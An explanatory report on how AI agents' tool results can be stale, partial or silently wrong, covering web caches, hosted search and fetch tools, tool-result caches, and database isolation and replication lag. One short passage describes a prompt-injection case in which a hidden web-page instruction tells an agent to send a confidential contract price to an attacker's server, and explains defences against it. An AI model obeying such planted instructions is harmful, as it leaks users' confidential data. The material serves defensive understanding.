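# How reliable are an AI agent's tools? Cached, stale, partial and filtered results

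## How an AI agent learns about the world through tools

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses again until the task is finished. On its own, a language model produces only text and can draw only on its training data and the text it is given. To find the price of a flight, the contents of a folder or the stock in a warehouse, it needs tools, which are programs that search the web, open files, query databases or call other companies' services. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and it counts the results of tool calls as "ground truth" that the agent can use to judge its progress.

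An AI agent receives a tool's result as text. That result ought to be "ground truth", but text that was correct an hour ago, or that omits half the records, can look exactly like text that is current and complete. An agent's reliability therefore depends partly on systems hidden from the model.

### The loop

The model writes requests to use tools, and other software carries them out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each tool and its inputs. To use one, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the inputs. An ordinary program runs the operation, adds the output to the conversation, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then writes either another request or a final answer. It receives only the tool's description and output, never its code. Anthropic runs some tools,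 such as web search, on its own servers, so even the developer who built the agent plays no part in producing the result.

The program around the model is the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the execution system that decides, among other things, what the model sees and how observations come back to it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and concludes that the harness determines what the agent can perceive. (In machine learning the word also has an older meaning, a suite of programs for testing models, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. Here it always means the program that runs a working agent's tool calls.)

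The context is the text before the model at a given step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manages its context. Codex adds each tool output to the end of the context and leaves the earlier text unchanged. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, so a file it read at the third call can still be in the context, word for word, at the fortieth, even if a colleague has since rewritten the file. The agent won't see the new version unless it reads the file again. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. From then on, the agent works from a condensed account of its earlier readings.

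### One question, followed through

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent whether the green kettle is in stock in Leeds. The model writes a call to a stock-checking tool, with the kettle's item number and the name of the warehouse.

The harness handles the call first, and it may answer without passing the call on. *ToolCaching* (2026) proposes storing the results of tool calls and reusing them for identical later requests, which saves time and money. The paper also warns that an encyclopedia entry may stay valid for weeks, while a sensor reading or a financial figure may expire in seconds. If another customer asked about the same kettle four minutes ago, the harness may return the number from that request.

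Otherwise the request goes to the shop's API, the interface that outside programs use to query the shop's systems. Another cache along the way, which stores recent replies, may return one that the API produced for someone else. If the request reaches the API, the API has to interpret it. The tool might send the location as "warehouse" when the API expects "site". Some APIs then return an error, while others ignore the unfamiliar field and count the green kettles in all the shop's warehouses.

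Behind the API there is often more than one database. A busy shop may record sales in a main database and answer queries from several copies, which are updated slightly late. A copy may therefore still list a kettle that sold a moment ago. The main database can also differ from what is on the shelf. If someone broke a kettle this morning, it stays listed as in stock until a clerk enters the loss.

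The reply can change again on its way back. The API may replace a count of one with the word "available", or send only the first page of a long list. The harness may shorten the output or drop a field the model needs, such as the time of the count. Finally, "In stock: 3" enters the context, where it gets older while the agent and the customer discuss delivery.

This whole path, from the kettles on the shelf to the text in the context, is the channel. Commercial shopping assistants have similar channels. For example, OpenAI asks merchants to supply ChatGPT with snapshots of their product feeds, including price and availability. An answer about stock based on such a feed can be no newer than the merchant's last snapshot.

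### Five properties of a channel

**Age** is how old the value is. Every value has an as-of time, the moment at which it was true at its source, and this can lie well before the moment of delivery. Delays along a channel add up. Let the database copy run up to 5 seconds behind, let the cache keep a reply for up to 60 seconds and the harness for up to 300, and let the agent act 120 seconds after reading. In the worst case each delay starts where the previous one ended, and the agent acts on a number that is

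5 + 60 + 300 + 120 = 485 seconds

old, about eight minutes, although every component stayed within its own limit.

Delays are longer on the open web. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked the search services of four companies for public values that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, so that they could tell from each value how old the answer was. They repeated the questions every 45 minutes for about three days. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

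**Version** is the committed state that an answer reflects. A database changes in completed steps called commits, and a very fresh answer can still predate the commit that matters. Suppose an agent reserves a kettle, the main database confirms the reservation, and one second later the agent reads the stock level from a copy that has not yet received the update. The number is barely a second out of date, but it describes the stock before the reservation, so an agent that relies on it may reserve a second kettle. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calls this "delayed visibility". It also lists the opposite problem, in which the agent's action suited the state it had seen but fails because another process has since changed that state.

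A result may lack **wholeness** if a tool reads data while it is being rewritten. If a nightly job is halfway through rewriting the shop's stock file, a partial read may return only the first half of the file, or new quantities beside old item numbers. Unlike an earlier version of the file, which was at least true once, a mixture of old and new data may not match any completed version of the shop's records.

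**Completeness** is whether the channel left anything out because of a size limit, a filter or a change of format. To test it, Chen and colleagues put unguessable codes at known depths in their own web pages and asked the services to repeat them. xAI's service returned every code from pages of up to 512 KB. It downloaded the 1 MB and 2 MB pages in full but returned only the codes in the first half megabyte.

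**Signalling** is whether the channel indicates a defect. An explicit failure returns an error the agent can read, such as "no such item" or "the server took too long". A silent failure returns a result that is marked as successful but does not correctly answer the request, with nothing in it to show this. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven of the APIs failed silently at least once.

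*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a commercial people-search service. A correctly written query for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. Using "vice_president" instead of the service's term, "vp", returned none. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out, so the service had evidently discarded it. All of these replies carried HTTP status 200, which indicates success.

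However, the status code alone does not show whether a failure is silent. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents an API that returns a 200 even when a page fetch fails, with an error code in the body of the reply. The agent can read that code, so the failure is explicit. An old value is not a silent failure either if its age is stated, as in "3 in stock as of 09:00". Error messages can also be out of date. Chen and colleagues served error pages, repaired them, and asked about them again. Anthropic's service made no new request to the repaired pages during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and it kept describing them as broken.

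A working term for the five properties taken together is the channel's reliability profile. It describes how the channel's results can differ from the present state, how often they do, whether the channel gives any sign of it, and what check would bring it to light. For Anthropic's web fetch tool, part of the profile looks like this:

| Property | Anthropic's web fetch tool |
|---|---|
| Age | Chen and colleagues asked about 90 homepages that change often: 65% of answers came from a copy more than an hour old, 7% from one more than a week old |
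| Version | The page as it stood at the last fetch; on two websites that Chen and colleagues ran themselves, the tool never asked whether a stored copy was still current |
| Wholeness | No field in the documented result shows whether the site was in the middle of an update |
| Completeness | All planted codes came back from pages of up to 2 MB, but text that a page's JavaScript supplies did not |
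| Signalling | The result includes the time of retrieval, and a failed fetch returns an error code |

Anthropic has added a setting to newer versions of the tool that lets a developer check a result by bypassing the stored copy. A profile like this should be dated, because Anthropic warns in its documentation that the caching behaviour may change. Chen and colleagues saw one such change in the middle of their study.

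### Stale, wrong, incomplete and planted results

A stale result was once correct but no longer matches its source. A wrong result was never the correct answer to the request. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, a broken calculator that might return 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. The figure of 160,884 people above is wrong in the same sense, though it may be an accurate count of something else. Everything in an incomplete result may be true, and the error arises when the reader assumes it is complete.

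An agent can usually fix a stale result by reading again later, once the caches along the way have dropped their old copies, but rereading doesn't help when a tool ignores a filter, because the tool returns the same wrong number each time.

The text alone is sometimes not enough to tell the cases apart. *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a post on the developer site Classmethod, describes asking Claude about a limit in Slack. Claude cited the right page of Slack's documentation but kept giving the limit as 101 rows and 10,000 characters, even after several changes of model. The page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The writer's best guess was that the fetch tool had returned an old copy from its cache, which would make the answer stale, but invented figures would have looked the same.

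This report covers tool results that mislead an agent without anyone intending it, such as stale data from a database copy that is slow to update. Results planted by an attacker are a different problem, because the attacker can study the agent's checks and write text to get past them. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page in the hope that an agent will read and obey them.

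A common defence against planted text makes results older. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026) explains that Codex's cached search mode uses an index maintained by OpenAI instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to hidden instructions but, in his words, "trades freshness for safety". Vaughan says cached search is the default in Codex's standard sandboxed modes. AWS's *Web Search* also uses a stored snapshot of the web unless the customer permits outside access. In OpenAI's *Web search* documentation for developers, however, live search is the default. Two agents using the same company's search can therefore see different versions of the same page because of one configuration setting.

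## Cached results and the age of an answer

Reusing a cached answer is convenient, but it can lead an agent to quote last Tuesday's price as today's. Caching is much older than AI agents, and the web's engineers wrote rules for how long a cached copy may be used, how to state its age, and how to check whether it still matches the original. Agent tools that fetch web pages rely on such caches, but little of the information about age reaches the model.

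### The rules for web caches

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and most agent tools use to request web pages. *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), an internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines how a cache between a website and its readers should behave.

A website can attach a freshness lifetime to a page, for example with the header `Cache-Control: max-age=3600`. (Headers are lines of information sent with a page but not part of its text.) A cache may then supply its copy for 3,600 seconds, or one hour, without contacting the website. Suppose the shop's page for the green kettle has this lifetime, a cache takes a copy at 10:00, and the shop raises the price at 10:20. The cache can keep supplying the old price until 11:00 without anyone violating the standard.

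In the standard, a copy is "fresh" until its age exceeds its lifetime, and "stale" after that. These terms describe whether a cache may reuse the copy, so a "fresh" copy of the kettle page can have the wrong price and a "stale" one can still be correct. Below, "expired" describes a copy that has outlived its lifetime, and "stale" keeps its earlier meaning of a result that no longer matches its source.

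A page often passes through several caches in a row, so each cache needs to know how old the page already is. According to O'Reilly's *Detailed Algorithms*, part of a handbook on HTTP, age runs from the moment the website's server sent the page or last confirmed that it was still valid. The `Age` header gives this age in seconds. In an example from the C++ Alliance, a page with a lifetime of 3,600 seconds arrives with an `Age` of 1,800, which leaves 1,800 seconds. Without the header, the next cache would start counting from zero and could keep the page until it was 5,400 seconds old. If the header is missing, the page may still have come from a cache.

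When a copy expires, the cache can check it instead of downloading the page again. The website's server labels each version of a page with a validator, which is either an identifier that changes with the content (an `ETag`) or the time of the last change. The cache sends this label back to the server. If the page still has the same label, the server replies with status 304, "Not Modified", and the cache keeps its copy and resets its age. If the label has changed, the server sends the new version. The check transfers very little data when the page is unchanged, and unlike a lifetime alone, it compares the copy with its source. Chen and colleagues saw no such checks from Anthropic's fetch tool on the two websites they ran.

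Many websites set no lifetime, in which case the standard lets a cache choose one. If the time of the last change is known, the lifetime is typically 10% of the time since then, so a page that last changed 100 days ago gets 10 days. The rule relies on stable pages staying stable, so when a page changes after a long time, caches may keep the old version for a long time.

A cache may even supply an expired copy if it has lost its connection to the website, if the requesting program accepts expired copies, or if the website has allowed them in advance, for instance to cover periods when its own server is failing. A website can also forbid caches from supplying expired copies. Under the previous version of the standard, an expired copy was supposed to carry a `Warning` header with the text "Response is Stale". Fielding and colleagues retired that header because few caches generated it and few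 programs showed it to users. They reasoned that a recipient could work out that a copy was stale from other headers, such as `Age`.

That reasoning requires the headers. A harness that fetches pages itself can use them to compare a page's age with its lifetime and add a line to the context such as "this copy is 40 minutes old". A model that receives only the page's text can't make that comparison.

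### How likely a copy is to be out of date

Search engines faced this problem early because they answer from stored copies of web pages that other people keep changing. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied how best to refresh such copies and checked their analysis against data they collected from 270 websites over more than four months.

Suppose a page changes at random moments, r times a day on average, and a change is equally likely at any moment, whatever happened before. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. In a very short time dt, the page stays the same with probability 1 − r·dt. Multiplying these probabilities together over t days gives e^(−rt), so a copy of age t is outdated with probability

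1 − e^(−rt)

For a page that changes once every 10 days on average, r is 0.1. The probability that a 3-day-old copy is outdated is 1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.26.

Now let a crawler, a program that visits pages to refresh the stored copies, visit this page every I days. The age of the copy climbs from 0 to I and then drops back to 0. Averaging e^(−rt) over that range gives the share of the time during which the copy is current, which is the average freshness:

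(1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

With a visit every 7 days, this comes to (1 − e^(−0.7)) / 0.7 = 0.72, so an agent that reads the copy at a random moment gets an outdated page 28% of the time.

It also matters how long the copy has been wrong. Counting from the first change that the crawler missed, and counting zero while the copy is current, the average over all moments is

I/2 − 1/r + (1 − e^(−rI)) / (r²I)

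which is 0.69 days for the same page. Since the copy is outdated only 28% of the time, an agent that does get an outdated copy gets one that has been wrong for about two and a half days on average.

We can use these formulas to judge whether a given delay matters. Chen and colleagues measured a delay of about eleven hours for Anthropic's search. In that time, a page that changes once every 10 days has a 4% chance of having changed, and a page that changes once a day has a 37% chance. A page that changes every hour is almost certain to have changed. The 10% rule for web caches also seems reasonable by this calculation. If a page last changed 100 days ago and we assume that is its usual interval, the chance that a copy is outdated when its 10-day lifetime ends is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%.

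An operator who wants the copies in a large index to be current more of the time, on average, has a reason to visit fast-changing pages less often than their rate of change would suggest. For example, a crawler might have one visit a day to divide between a page that changes once every 10 days and a page that changes 10 times a day. If it visits them in proportion to how often they change, each copy is current about 10% of the time. If it visits them equally often, the slow page is current 91% of the time and the fast page 5%, for an average of 48%. An agent is therefore better off fetching fast-changing pages live. Operators also consider how often people ask for each page, which can be a reason to visit popular fast-changing pages more often.

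The assumption of random change is a simplification, because people edit web pages and tend to work regular hours. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes it as still the most standard assumption in the field. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a large study in which most pages changed during US working hours, between 5 am and 5 pm Silicon Valley time on weekdays. If all of a page's changes fell in those hours, a copy taken on Friday evening would stay up to date until Monday morning. If the page changed once every 10 days on average, a copy taken at 5 am on Tuesday would have a 13% chance of being outdated by 5 pm, compared with 5% under the simple formula.

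The rate of change should also be that of the fact the agent needs, not of the whole page. A newspaper's homepage may change every few minutes while the phone number at the bottom stays the same for years, so an outdated copy can still give the right number. A price list may stay the same for months and then change on a date the company announced in advance, which an average rate doesn't capture.

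### Hosted search and fetch tools

Hosted web tools run on the provider's servers, so the provider decides which stored copies of pages a developer's agent may see. Companies sometimes imply that these tools read the web directly. Anthropic, for example, says its fetch tool adds "live web content" to Claude's context, but also warns that the tool caches results and may not return the latest version of a page.

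The current documentation for Anthropic's web fetch tool (*網頁擷取工具* in the Chinese edition) describes a `use_cache` setting, which is on by default. Turning it off makes the tool fetch the page again, which takes longer, so Anthropic recommends doing this only when a user explicitly asks for the latest content or when the source changes quickly. The setting requires version `web_fetch_20260309` or later of the tool. Deployments that Microsoft hosts on Azure offer only the basic version from 2025, which lacks this setting.

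The developer sets `use_cache` in the tool's definition. Claude's request contains the page's address, and the documentation describes no way for Claude to bypass the cache for a single suspicious result. If the developer has left the cache on, requesting the page again may return the same copy.

Each result from the tool carries a field named `retrieved_at`, which Anthropic defines as the time when the content was retrieved. This is clear for a page fetched live, but for a stored copy it could mean either when the page was originally fetched or when the tool took the copy out of its cache. An agent could work out the copy's age from the original fetch time, but the later time would put today's date on a week-old copy, which is worse than no date. A developer who intends to rely on the field should check which time it gives by fetching a page whose history they know.

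By contrast, OpenAI says its web search tool for developers has live access unless a developer sets `external_web_access` to false, which restricts it to cached and indexed results. An older version, `web_search_preview`, ignores this setting and behaves as if live access were on, so a developer may wrongly believe they have switched it off. The hour's delay that Chen and colleagues measured shows that live access does not guarantee a current answer. The citations include each page's address and title but not when it was retrieved. OpenAI does label some real-time feeds for sport, weather and finance in the list of sources, so a developer can at least tell that a figure came from a feed and not from a stored page.

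OpenAI offers some organisations that use ChatGPT a version of search that never accesses the live web. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* says that OpenAI makes no commitment about how often it refreshes any particular address, and that results may not include the time at which it stored the page. It advises against using offline search for work that needs proof of what a page contained at a given moment. ChatGPT may not display a label when offline search is on, so a user may have to infer it from the results, for example when a page is older than the live version or is unavailable because the index lacks it.

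Amazon Bedrock, the AI model service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, copies OpenAI's `external_web_access` setting, but turning it on does not yet give the model access to the live web. AWS keeps the setting on by default so that developers don't have to rewrite programs made for OpenAI's service, but its standard permissions do not allow outside access. A request with the setting on therefore fails an authorisation check, and the model answers from AWS's stored pages and reports that it could not reach the outside web. Even customers who grant the extra permission get stored pages for now, because AWS has not yet connected the tool to the live web. AWS also runs a separate search and fetch system in each region and does not share index data between them, so customers in Virginia and Oregon may not see the same copy of a page.

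| Tool | Source of pages by default | How to change it | Information about age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web fetch | Stored copies allowed | Developer turns off `use_cache` in newer versions | `retrieved_at`, with its meaning for stored copies unspecified |
| OpenAI's web search for developers | Live access | Developer turns off `external_web_access` | No retrieval time in citations |
| ChatGPT offline search | OpenAI's index and cache | An administrator or OpenAI changes the workspace's configuration | Time of storage may be missing |
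| Amazon Bedrock's web search | AWS's index and cache | Not possible yet | Title, address and excerpt only |

A program that moves from OpenAI's service to Bedrock can therefore switch from live pages to stored ones without any change to its settings. Its developer would find out only if they saw the model's remark about outside access or if somebody noticed an old answer.

### One user's diagnosis

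The Slack case shows how hard it is to trace an old answer to a cache from the outside. In a post published on Classmethod on 30 July 2026, the writer described researching a type of table that Slack had recently added to its messages. Claude gave a limit of 101 rows, but Slack's page listed 201. After reaching a usage limit with Claude, the writer switched to ChatGPT, which gave the figures on Slack's page.

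The writer's guess that the fetch tool had cached an old copy of the page is plausible. Claude's figures stayed the same each time the model changed, as one would expect if every model received the same stored page. Models that were inventing numbers would be less likely to agree. The feature was also new, and limits on new features often change.

But the post doesn't confirm that the cache was the cause. Fetching the page again with `use_cache` turned off would have tested this, but the writer found no way to change that setting in Claude's chat application. An archived copy of Slack's page with the lower limit would also have helped, because it would have shown that 101 was once correct. Without either piece of evidence, the old figures could have come from another page or from an excerpt in a search result.

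The writer suggests having several AI tools review important answers. That worked here, probably because the two tools reached Slack's page in different ways. Two agents that shared a cache would both have given the same wrong answer.

### Why operators choose cached search

Despite these problems, a company may choose stored pages, mainly for security. Cached search reduces an agent's exposure to hidden instructions and avoids live requests, which can leak information.

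Suppose an agent has read a confidential contract and then opens a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction. The instruction is to open an address on the attacker's server, with the contract's price added to the end. If the agent obeys, the attacker has the price as soon as the request arrives. If the tool can supply only stored copies, no request reaches the attacker's server, so the attack fails even if the agent obeys.

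Anthropic warns developers about this kind of leak and limits it in a different way. Its fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in earlier search results. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, the tool also rejects addresses that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless the user's message or the developer's instructions contain the same key. The tool can still access live pages under these rules, and Anthropic says some risk remains.

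Ordinary searches can also reveal sensitive information, such as the identity of a law firm's client or a planned takeover. OpenAI says that offline search makes queries less likely to reach an outside search provider, and it offers this mode to organisations with strict data-handling rules, including some in healthcare and government. AWS promises that a customer's request data stays within AWS's own systems by default.

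Cached search can still expose an agent to malicious instructions, because a crawler can save a page with hidden instructions as easily as any other page. OpenAI lists both malicious instructions and outdated information among the remaining risks of offline search. For current information, it recommends live search where the organisation permits it, or giving ChatGPT the source material directly.

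### Caches of tool results

The harness, or a service beside it, can also cache tool results so that repeated calls don't have to run again. *ToolCaching* found that more than 40% of tool calls were repeats in one set of film-recommendation tasks.

The system in that paper identifies each request by the name of the tool and its inputs, so a weather request for New York on 1 May always has the same key, regardless of the order in which the model writes the inputs. A language model then sorts requests into questions and commands. The system never caches commands, such as sending a message, because returning an old confirmation would leave the new message unsent. Questions get a suggested lifetime of 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 for the results of calculations and 3,600 for settled knowledge. The system doesn't cache anything with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less.

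In a test on 50 requests, the language model separated questions from commands correctly 98% of the time and chose the right lifetime 92% of the time. Choosing too long a lifetime can leave the cache returning outdated answers. For example, the model might treat the shop's stock level as settled knowledge and let the cache keep it for an hour. If the stock changes every 20 minutes on average, the stored number would be current only 32% of the time, according to the formula for average freshness.

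*ToolCaching* reports up to 34% less waiting and up to 11% more reuse of cached answers than simpler caches. Its experiments do not measure how many reused answers were out of date, so they do not show how often the cache would mislead an agent.

AWS's *AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results*, a guide to controlling the cost of agents, recommends reusing results even for requests that are only similar to earlier ones. The system turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for an earlier request with nearly the same numbers, so it can recognize the same question in different words. If the similarity threshold is too loose, it could also match "green kettle, Leeds" with "green kettle, Leicester". The agent would then get an answer that was never correct for its question, even if the answer was recent.

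The same guide describes a good remedy for stale results when the developer controls the source. The source sends a notice when its data changes, and the cache immediately deletes the affected results. AWS points out that without these notices, developers must choose between long cache lifetimes, which produce stale results, and short ones, which save little. This approach helps less with other people's websites, which rarely notify an agent's cache when their data changes.

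A cache can also defeat an agent's attempt to check a result. AWS treats repeated calls within one session as waste, and they often are, but an agent may repeat a call because it doubts the first answer or expects something to have changed. If the cache returns the stored result, the agent may take the repeated answer as confirmation.

The problem is worst when the agent itself has made the change. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a file, edits it, and reads it again. Both reads call the same tool with the same file name, so a cache that matches only on the request returns the text from before the edit. The agent could conclude that its edit had failed and make it again.

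Their system, TVCACHE, avoids this by reusing a result only if the agent has made exactly the same earlier tool calls in the same order. They built it for a stage of training in which a model attempts the same task many times, each time in its own sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer system. Attempts often begin with the same steps, such as downloading and building the same program. TVCACHE stores the past sequences of calls as a tree and checks the current attempt against them. In the file example, the second read follows an edit and the first does not, so they can't share a result.

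If only the beginning of the history matches, TVCACHE goes to the last matching step. If it has a saved snapshot of the sandbox at that step, it copies the snapshot and runs only the remaining calls. Otherwise it runs the whole sequence again in a new sandbox. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues report that up to 70% of calls could reuse a result and that the median tool call time fell by a factor of up to 6.9. They also measured the effect on the quality of the work, which *ToolCaching* did not, and found that the models' training scores were no worse.

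The method uses the history of calls as a stand-in for the state of the sandbox, which works when nothing else can change the sandbox. It wouldn't work for the shop's warehouse, because an agent can make the same calls in the same order on Monday and Tuesday while other customers buy kettles in between. A cache there also needs an expiry time or notifications when the stock changes.

### Prompt caches

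AI companies also offer a prompt cache, which is easily confused with a cache of tool results. A model normally has to process the whole context every time it runs, even though most of the text is unchanged. With a prompt cache, the provider stores the work already done on the unchanged opening part and charges less for reusing it. The model still receives exactly the same text, so switching the prompt cache on or off doesn't change how old a page is.

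The names make the confusion worse. In an earlier edition of its fetch documentation, Anthropic explained that prompt caching lets developers reuse "cached fetch results" across a conversation, meaning pages already in the context. Developers control prompt caching with `cache_control`, while `use_cache` determines whether the fetch tool may return a stored page. They may also see a count of "cache read" tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure usage. A high count shows that the provider saved some processing, but not how old any page is.

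Prompt caching makes it cheaper to keep old tool results in a long conversation, but the results still age as they would without it.

### Current copies of outdated pages

Every method so far compares a copy with its source, so none of them helps if the source itself is out of date, as seems to have happened at Amazon in March 2026.

In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (*Fortune*, 12 March), Roytburg (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* account of four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in a single week. One of them kept customers from checking out for about six hours. According to the *Financial Times*, an internal document written for a meeting had listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

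Amazon disputed this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and it denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Roytburg presents this alongside internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site.

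The accounts conflict over how much AI contributed to the outages overall. The explanation involving the wiki comes only from Amazon, which has an interest in a narrow account and did not publish the page or the advice. The word "inferred" also leaves unclear how much of the mistake was in the wiki and how much the tool added.

If Amazon's account is right, a live fetch would not have helped, because the wiki itself was outdated. A validator would have confirmed that the copy matched the page, and a correct `retrieved_at` would have shown the current time.

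The chance of a correct answer therefore has a ceiling that no refresh can raise. Let p be the probability that a page is already wrong when a tool copies it, and r the rate at which the fact itself changes. After t days, the copy is right with probability

(1 − p) × e^(−rt)

If 20% of a company's wiki pages are wrong and rt is 0.3, as in the earlier example, a stored copy is right 59% of the time. Fetching every page live raises this to 80%, and raising it further requires correcting the wiki itself.

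The date of the last edit is an unreliable sign of whether a page has been neglected. Somebody may have fixed a spelling mistake yesterday in instructions that have been wrong for two years, and a page untouched for ten years may describe something that never changes. Web caches that follow the 10% rule give a page last edited 1,000 days ago a lifetime of 100 days, whether it is still accurate or has been neglected.

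## Database reads that return an earlier committed value

An agent that bypasses every cache and queries a database directly can still get an old value. Databases sometimes return earlier values by design, either to give a program a stable view of the data while it works or because a copy of the database can answer faster than the original. These values look normal because they were once correct.

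### Transactions and snapshots

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. To refund a customer, for example, a shop's program might record the refund on the order and subtract the money from the day's takings. If both steps succeed, the program commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent and visible to others. If something goes wrong, the database rolls the transaction back and discards its changes.

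A database runs many transactions at the same time, so it needs a rule for which changes each one can read. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, keeps several versions of its data and answers each query from a snapshot of the data other transactions had committed by a particular moment. The transaction's isolation level determines that moment.

According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, a chapter of the database's manual, the default level is Read Committed, which takes a new snapshot for every query. At a stricter level, Repeatable Read, all the queries in a transaction use the snapshot from its first query. Suppose the shop's stock tool opens a transaction and counts the green kettles several times while customers keep buying them:

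| Time | Event | Result under Read Committed | Result under Repeatable Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The tool reads the stock | 3 | 3 |
| 10:05 | A customer buys a kettle | | |
| 10:06 | The tool reads again | 2 | 3 |
| 10:30 | Another customer buys one | | |
| 10:31 | The tool reads again | 1 | 3 |
| 10:32 | The tool starts a new transaction and reads | 1 | 1 |

Repeatable Read is useful for work such as a financial report, whose totals might not add up if the figures changed halfway through. An ordinary program may finish such a transaction in a fraction of a second, but an agent can spend minutes between tool calls while the model writes or the customer thinks. If the harness keeps one Repeatable Read transaction open for the whole conversation, the agent can read the stock twenty times and get 3 every time, which looks like confirmation even if the stock has changed. Getting the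 current number requires a new transaction, and the model may have no tool for starting one. PostgreSQL's documentation advises against leaving connections idle inside a transaction for longer than necessary, and the database has an optional timeout that disconnects them. A harness can avoid the problem by using a separate transaction for each call.

If a Repeatable Read transaction tries to change a row that another transaction has changed since the snapshot, PostgreSQL cancels the Repeatable Read transaction with the error "could not serialize access due to concurrent update", and the program has to retry it. But a transaction that only reads never gets this error. If an agent reads the old stock level and then emails a customer to promise a kettle, PostgreSQL can't detect the mistake because the email is sent outside the database.

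Under Read Committed, an agent can still act on an old value in its context. Suppose the agent reads a stock of 3 kettles, sells one and sets the stock to 2. If another customer bought a kettle between the read and the write, the stock should now be 1, and the agent has erased the other sale. Postgres Pro, a company that develops software based on PostgreSQL, warns in its course material that Read Committed allows such lost updates. The agent's tool could prevent the error by having the database subtract one from the current stock, because PostgreSQL applies the subtraction to the latest version of the row. A conditional write, which succeeds only if the row still has the value the agent read, would also prevent it.

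A stable snapshot can also be misleading. In an example from PostgreSQL's manual, a Repeatable Read transaction reads that a batch is complete but misses one of its records. The strictest level, Serializable, prevents this by cancelling transactions whose combined effect could not have come from running them one at a time. According to the manual, applications must not rely on anything they read in a transaction that the database later cancels. An ordinary program can discard those values and try again, but they stay in an agent's context unless the harness removes them.

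### Dirty reads

The old values described so far were all committed at some point. A dirty read instead returns data that another transaction has written but not yet committed. If that transaction is rolled back, the read has returned data that "never actually existed", as Postgres Pro explains. For example, a clerk might enter the price of the £40 kettle as £4, notice the mistake and cancel the change before committing it. An agent that read the price in between could offer the kettle for £4.

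The SQL standard permits dirty reads at its weakest isolation level, Read Uncommitted. PostgreSQL accepts a request for that level but treats it as Read Committed, which prevents dirty reads.

The distinction helps when someone investigates a wrong answer. A history of prices would show when an earlier committed value was right, but it would not include a dirty value that the clerk cancelled, because that value was never committed.

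### Copies that lag behind

Like the shop, many busy services answer queries from replicas, which are copies of a main database called the primary. Replication lag is the time a committed change takes to get from the primary to a replica. A program that reads from a replica during this time gets the value from before the change, even if it takes a new snapshot.

The primary could wait for every replica before confirming a change, but this would slow down writes, and a single broken replica could block them all. Many systems instead use eventual consistency, which means that the replicas will end up with the same data if nobody makes further changes, but with no limit on how long this takes.

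DynamoDB, an AWS database service, uses eventual consistency for reads by default. According to AWS's *Consistency Model*, a read may therefore miss a recently completed write, though all copies usually agree within a second. In an AWS support article, a developer stores a record and gets HTTP status 200, but the next read doesn't find it, even though both operations worked as designed. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB FAQs* suggests repeating the read after a short time.

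Developers can also set `ConsistentRead` to true, which makes a read reflect every write that DynamoDB had already confirmed. These strongly consistent reads use more capacity. *Consistency*, part of an online guide to DynamoDB, explains that a global secondary index allows only eventually consistent reads. This kind of index lets a program find records by another field, such as a customer's email address instead of an order number. An agent might therefore get a current answer when it looks up an order by number and an older one when it searches by email, even though both tools use the same database.

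### A refund issued twice

Replication lag is especially awkward when an agent checks its own work. Suppose a customer returns a £40 kettle and the agent issues a refund. The refund tool sends back only "request received", so the agent looks up the order to confirm the refund. The refund tool writes to the primary database, but the lookup tool reads from a replica that is 2 seconds behind.

| Seconds after the first refund | Event | Refunds on the primary | Refunds on the replica |
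|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The primary commits the refund | £40 | £0 |
| 0.5 | The agent reads the replica and finds no refund | £40 | £0 |
| 1.5 | The agent issues the refund again | £80 | £0 |
| 2.0 | The first refund reaches the replica | £80 | £40 |
| 3.5 | The second refund reaches the replica | £80 | £80 |

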